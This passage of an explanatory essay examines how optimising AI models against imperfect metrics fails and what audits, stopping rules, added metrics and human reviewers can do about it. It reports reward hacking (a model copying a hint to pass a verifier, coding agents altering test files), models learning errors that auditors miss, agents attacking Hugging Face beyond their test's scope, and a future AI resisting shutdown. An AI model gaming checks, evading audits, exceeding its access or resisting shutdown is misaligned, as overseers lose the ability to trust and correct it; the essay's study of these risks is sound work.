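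As before, *p* is the share of answers the verifier accepts, and *q* is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Reward can rise while correctness falls if *q* grows fast enough.

Moya and colleagues also work out when *q* grows. In their simplest case, a model chooses between one correct answer, one accepted error and one rejected answer. If *p*<sub>G</sub> and *p*<sub>H</sub> are the probabilities of the correct answer and the accepted error, the logarithm of *p*<sub>H</sub>/*p*<sub>G</sub> changes at the rate

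(1 − *p*)(*p*<sub>H</sub> − *p*<sub>G</sub>).

Whichever accepted answer is more common gains on the other, because the model tries it more often and so collects more reward for it.

In larger models, the rejected answers matter too. Suppose correct answers tend to be longer than rejected ones, and wrong answers that the verifier accepts are longer still. A model that learns to write more will then move towards those wrong answers. In simulations where the verifier accepted two thirds of answers at the start, correctness rose throughout if 10% of accepted answers were wrong, rose and then fell if 30% were, and fell throughout if half were. With the share at 30%, changing only the rejected answers could make the fall begin almost at once or prevent it.

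A developer cannot tell from the training record alone whether a metric is failing, even though the record contains every question, answer, verdict and update. Suppose two developers run the same training with the same verifier and the same random choices. One only wants code that passes the tests, so every accepted answer is correct. The other also wants the code to be readable, so some accepted answers are wrong. The two models start out identical, so they give the same first answer, receive the same verdict and get the same update, and this repeats until training ends. Because the resulting records are identical, an alarm based only on the record must go off for both developers or for neither.

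Knowing that some accepted answers are wrong doesn't reveal which ones. Suppose two changes to a calendar program pass its tests. One adds a special case for years divisible by 100, as the leap year rules require, while the other adds one for the only date in the tests, just to pass them. Because both changes get the same verdict, no automatic correction based on verdicts alone can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also losing correct answers.

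These results rule out a guarantee, but they don't mean that every monitor fails. Anyone who knows how leap years work can tell the two changes apart by reading them. Practical monitors also use outside knowledge or assumptions. Some look for signs of cheating in a model's reasoning, and others measure how much reasoning the model needs to pass, since a model that passes with hardly any may be using a shortcut.

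Moya and colleagues assume that the verifier and the set of questions stay fixed, that the verifier never rejects a correct answer, and that training follows the exact direction of steepest improvement in reward. Allowing the verifier to reject some correct answers wouldn't make errors easier to detect.

### What audits add

An audit shows whether a particular accepted answer is correct. Moya and colleagues use audits to correct training as it runs. At each step, their algorithm uses the audited answers to estimate which change to the model would make accepted errors rarer, and adds that change to the usual update. This correction could also make correct answers rarer, since both kinds of answer depend on the same parameters. The algorithm therefore removes the part of the correction that would affect the overall acceptance rate. If the acceptance rate keeps rising while accepted errors become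 rarer, correct answers must be becoming more common.

The researchers proved that this works if the audits cover all the errors the model makes and the correction is strong enough to outweigh the reward for those errors. They tested it with partial audits on a small language model. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a table, but the verifier checked only the last pair. Every question included a hint that ended with the right pair but was wrong before that, so the model could earn the full reward by copying the hint.

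| | Accepted | Correct | Audits per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% | None |
| After training without audits | 99.4% | 2.2% | None |
| After training with audits of every accepted answer | 98.9% | 97.2% | 293 |
| After training with audits of a quarter of them | 99.5% | 95.2% | 72 |

The acceptance rate after training is about 99% in all three cases, so it doesn't distinguish a model that is nearly always right from one that is nearly always wrong. A simpler correction, which doesn't protect the acceptance rate, took longer but did just as well by the end of training (98.4% correct with full audits and 96.1% with a quarter). So the benefit came mainly from the audits rather than the details of the algorithm.

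Auditing was easy in this case. More than half of the accepted answers were wrong at the start, so even a few audits would find errors, and the audits were always right. Most developers have to look for rarer errors with less reliable auditors.

### How many audits it takes

If a share *q* of accepted answers is wrong, the probability that *n* random audits find no errors is (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The next table shows how many audits give a 95% chance of finding at least one error, and how long they take at one minute or 20 minutes each.

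| Accepted answers that are wrong | Audits needed | At 1 minute each | At 20 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 14 minutes | 5 hours |
| 5% | 59 | 1 hour | 20 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 5 hours | 100 hours |
| 0.5% | 598 | 10 hours | 199 hours |

For small shares, the number is about 3/*q*, so errors that are ten times as rare take about ten times as many audits to find. This assumes perfect auditors. If 5% of accepted answers are wrong and auditors miss half of the errors, the number of audits needed rises from 59 to 119. Auditors can also reject correct answers. If 0.5% of accepted answers are wrong and auditors mistakenly reject 1% of correct ones, 1,000 audited answers will include about five real errors and ten false alarms.

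The timing of audits also matters. If 0.5% of accepted answers are wrong before training, 59 audits have only a 26% chance of finding an error. If training then raises the share to 5%, another 59 audits have a 95% chance. In the experiment with train puzzles, reward hacking appeared only after about 250 steps. A developer with a limited budget should therefore spread audits over the whole training run.

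Developers can also audit suspicious answers more often than others, as long as every accepted answer has some chance of being audited. Suppose a coding agent has written 1,000 accepted changes, and 100 of them alter test files. A maintainer reads 50 of those 100 and finds 20 errors, then reads 45 of the other 900 and finds two. Each error found in the first group represents about two errors, and each one in the second group represents about 20, so the estimated total is 40 + 40 = 80 errors, or 8% of the accepted changes. This takes only 95 reviews, but the estimate is rough, because finding one more error in the second group would raise it to 10%.

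How well people can steer a system therefore depends on having a second check, separate from the metric, and on how accurate that check is and how much effort it takes. In the train puzzles, a program could catch the trick with almost no effort by renaming the trains. Checking a change to a large library takes a maintainer's time, and checking a research paper can take an expert several days. The task determines this effort before anyone chooses a metric, so an easy and trustworthy second check is itself a feature of the task. Wei's and Karpathy's lists of what makes a task trainable describe the check that provides the reward, but they don't include a second one to test it against.

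A developer who trains on audit results also needs to keep some audits out of training. Otherwise the model may learn to make errors that the auditors miss, and the audits will then have the same weakness as the original metric.

### Stopping before the goal declines

If optimising a metric at first improves performance on the real goal and then worsens it, a developer can avoid the harm by stopping in time. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derive a rule for when to stop in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They simulated simple worlds, such as an agent moving on a grid, and made proxy rewards by mixing the true reward with a random one. In 19.3% of their experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation increased. This figure depends on how they built the proxies, so it doesn't show how often the pattern occurs elsewhere.

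Their rule treats the proxy and the goal as two directions with an angle between them, like the economists' measure of distortion. The goal is like north, and the proxy is like a compass that may be up to 30 degrees off. In an open field, someone who follows the compass always gets further north. If they reach a wall, they can only move along it in whichever direction is closer to the compass reading, and this may take them south. The walls stand for the limits on what a system can do.

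The walker can't see which way is north, but they can measure how far each step takes them in the compass's direction. If the compass could be off by up to 30 degrees, they might be moving south once a one-metre step takes them less than half a metre in that direction. In general, the threshold, as a fraction of the step's length, is the sine of the largest possible error. A better proxy has a smaller error and therefore a lower threshold, so the developer can optimise for longer.

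Stopping by this rule prevented the fall in every experiment, but it also lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world, because the rule guards against the worst case. If a compass may be off by 30 degrees, a walker sliding along a wall at 70 degrees to the compass reading should stop, because north may be 100 degrees away from their path. But if the error is in the other direction, north is only 40 degrees away and they would have done better to continue.

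The rule requires a reliable upper limit on the angle. If the true angle is larger than the developer thinks, stopping may do no better than optimising indefinitely. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expensive evaluations of the goal, such as expert judgement, so the developer again needs a trustworthy second check.

Penalising a model for moving away from its starting point is a softer way of limiting optimisation. Moya and colleagues show that the share of answers that are accepted errors can change by at most the square root of half the KL divergence, which measures how far the model has moved. If the KL divergence is 0.02, the share can rise by at most 10 percentage points. But the same limit applies to the share of correct answers, so it restricts improvement too. Once the KL divergence reaches 2, the limit is 100 percentage points, so it no longer rules out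 any change. Choosing the best of 100 answers gives a KL divergence of 3.6.

Neth's rule of stopping once things get worse requires less information. People only need to know whether things are improving, not how good they are. After stopping, they can look for a better proxy. The rule may not lead to the best result, or even to any improvement, because progress toward the goal could start falling immediately. It also works only if people can stop. An institution may be legally bound to a target, and a future AI system might resist being switched off.

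Neth sees two further difficulties. The harm may appear late, as when maintainers discover months later that they can't understand an agent's code. A decline may also have another cause. A library could be getting more bug reports because the agent's changes are bad or because the library has gained many new users. Developers can separate these causes by letting the agent work on a random half of similar projects and comparing the two halves. Delay is harder to deal with because no comparison can reveal harm that hasn't happened yet.

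### Changing the metric or adding others

A metric that has stopped being useful can be replaced. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a way to do this that leads to the best possible state under their assumptions. At each stage, the proxy includes the attribute people would gain most from increasing and the one they would lose least from reducing, while all other attributes stay constant.

In the earlier recommendation site example, revenue and engagement are at 1 each, diversity and well-being are at 7 each, and the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Optimizing a proxy of revenue plus well-being would move both to 5 and raise true utility from 16 to 18. Switching to a proxy of engagement plus diversity would then move those two to 5 as well and raise utility to 20, the highest possible value.

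To do this, the site would have to measure well-being, but it uses a proxy only because it can't. This is Neth's main objection to the strongest remedies. Changing proxies in this way also requires knowing how much each attribute contributes to true utility and holding constant attributes that nobody can measure.

Neth's objection is right about this method, but it applies less to audits, because a goal that is impractical to measure for every output can be practical to measure for a sample. A maintainer who can't read all of an agent's 10,000 changes may still be able to read 59 of them. The objection is most serious for goals that nobody can measure reliably even once, such as whether a system would still behave well in a situation too dangerous to test.

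Neth also accepts that changing proxies can help without reaching the ideal. When an AI system passes a test of intelligence and sceptics demand a harder one, people often accuse them of moving the goalposts. Neth thinks the demand is often reasonable, because the test was only a proxy and the system has shown where the test falls short. The same reasoning supports replacing a flawed coding benchmark, provided someone checks the replacement. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and later found serious flaws in it too.

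Developers can also use several metrics at once. If two checks each accept 10% of wrong answers and their mistakes are independent, only 1% of wrong answers will pass both. If they make the same mistakes, the second check adds nothing. Requiring an answer to pass both checks can also reject more correct answers. If each check independently rejects 10% of correct answers, together they reject 19%.

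Similar checks are hard to make independent. The two rubric judges described earlier made mostly the same kinds of mistakes, although one made far fewer. Moya and colleagues also note that combining several reward models can leave errors uncorrected. Measures that work in different ways, such as a test suite and a maintainer's reading, are more likely to catch each other's mistakes. Even so, Neth points out that a set of proxies can miss something that none of them measures.

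If the reward averages a test score and a readability score, an agent can make up for unreadable code by passing more tests. Setting a minimum for each score prevents this. A developer can also leave one metric out of training and compare it with the others. If the training score keeps rising while the held-out metric stays flat, the developer knows where to audit next.

### Combining a metric with a reviewer's judgement

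*Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1994) compares a formal contract based on an objective measure with an informal promise to reward what the employer judges to be good work. In some circumstances, the two are profitable only in combination. A better objective measure can make the working relationship more valuable, so the employer has less reason to end it by breaking the informal promise.

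The same division of work applies to training an AI model, although that reason for it doesn't. Tests can reject broken code with little effort and in any quantity, and maintainers can then judge whether the rest is clear and useful. The paper also considers using judgement to decide how much the objective measure should count. METR did something similar when it declined to rely on any of GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons.

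This remedy requires enough time from people who can recognise good work. If a coding agent produces 1,000 changes a day and each takes 20 minutes to review, reviewing one day's changes takes about 333 hours. Using another AI model as the reviewer saves that time, but its ratings are a new metric that can also fail.

Reviewers also need the power to overrule a metric. Some expert testers had doubts about the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, but those doubts could have helped only if OpenAI had acted on them.

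### Simpler metrics and narrower tasks

All of these remedies try to manage an imperfect metric for an existing task. The economist Daron Acemoglu proposes changing the task instead in *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (The Korea Times, October 2026). He thinks AI companies should optimise for simpler metrics that are harder to game and, more importantly, build applications for narrow domains, with metrics carefully designed for each.

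Acemoglu argues that companies train models for user approval, engagement, task completion and test scores, and that this leads to cheating, overconfidence and sycophancy. He sees this in the attack on Hugging Face, where one agent reasoned: "External infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." Companies also keep adjusting the same general model for different kinds of work, so training for a metric in coding might distort how the model behaves elsewhere. He calls the result "distorted intelligence" and compares it to a car with an impressive engine but faulty steering and brakes. He argues that if a company optimised a model for legal work and used it only for that, its efforts to meet the metric shouldn't cause broader problems.

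He presents this as a suspicion, and says the models are too complex and opaque for anyone to know for sure. Moya and colleagues provide some evidence for it, citing studies in which models that had learned reward hacking went on to tamper with their rewards or misbehave more broadly. These studies support his concern about flawed metrics, but don't show that every new skill distorts the rest of a model.

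People can see what a simple metric rewards and work out how it might go wrong, which is harder with a reward made of many parts, like the one for the GPT-4o update. But a simple metric can still be easy to game. Employees could inflate a count of AI tokens, for example, by giving the AI pointless tasks. A simple metric may also leave out more of the goal.

Narrowing a task is more promising, because it can make the goal clear and the measurement nearly complete. "Legal work" is far too broad, but the task could be narrowed to finding every clause in a lease that lets the tenant leave early. Lawyers can mark these clauses in a sample of leases, and the metric can count the clauses the system misses and the ones it wrongly includes. If a lawyer can check a lease in ten minutes, 59 audits take about ten hours, so this second check is practical.

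Even a system with a narrow task needs limits on what it can access to be safe. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were working on a cybersecurity test with a precise score, but they could reach systems outside the test.

Training on a narrow range of tasks could even make some tricks easier to learn. In the multiplication experiment by Li and colleagues, errors accepted as correct did more harm when many problems shared them. If every task in a narrow domain uses the same flawed check, a trick that works once may work every time. Because the experiment used a tiny model, it is a reason to test narrow systems carefully but not a reason to avoid them.

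The larger drawback is that people can't narrow some work in this way. A tenant deciding whether to sign a lease has to consider their plans, savings, the other flats available and how the landlord is likely to behave, as well as which clauses allow an early exit. Acemoglu himself told Fortune (2026) that huge productivity gains from automation would require "something close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence). By that account, narrow applications would bring smaller gains.

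Dividing broad work into narrow parts doesn't fully solve this problem, because someone still has to choose the parts and put the results together. A law firm advising a tenant on a lease could have one system find the exit clauses, another calculate the total rent and a third check the deposit rules, each with a reliable metric. All three could be right and the tenant could still get bad advice, because none of the metrics measures whether this is the right flat to rent.
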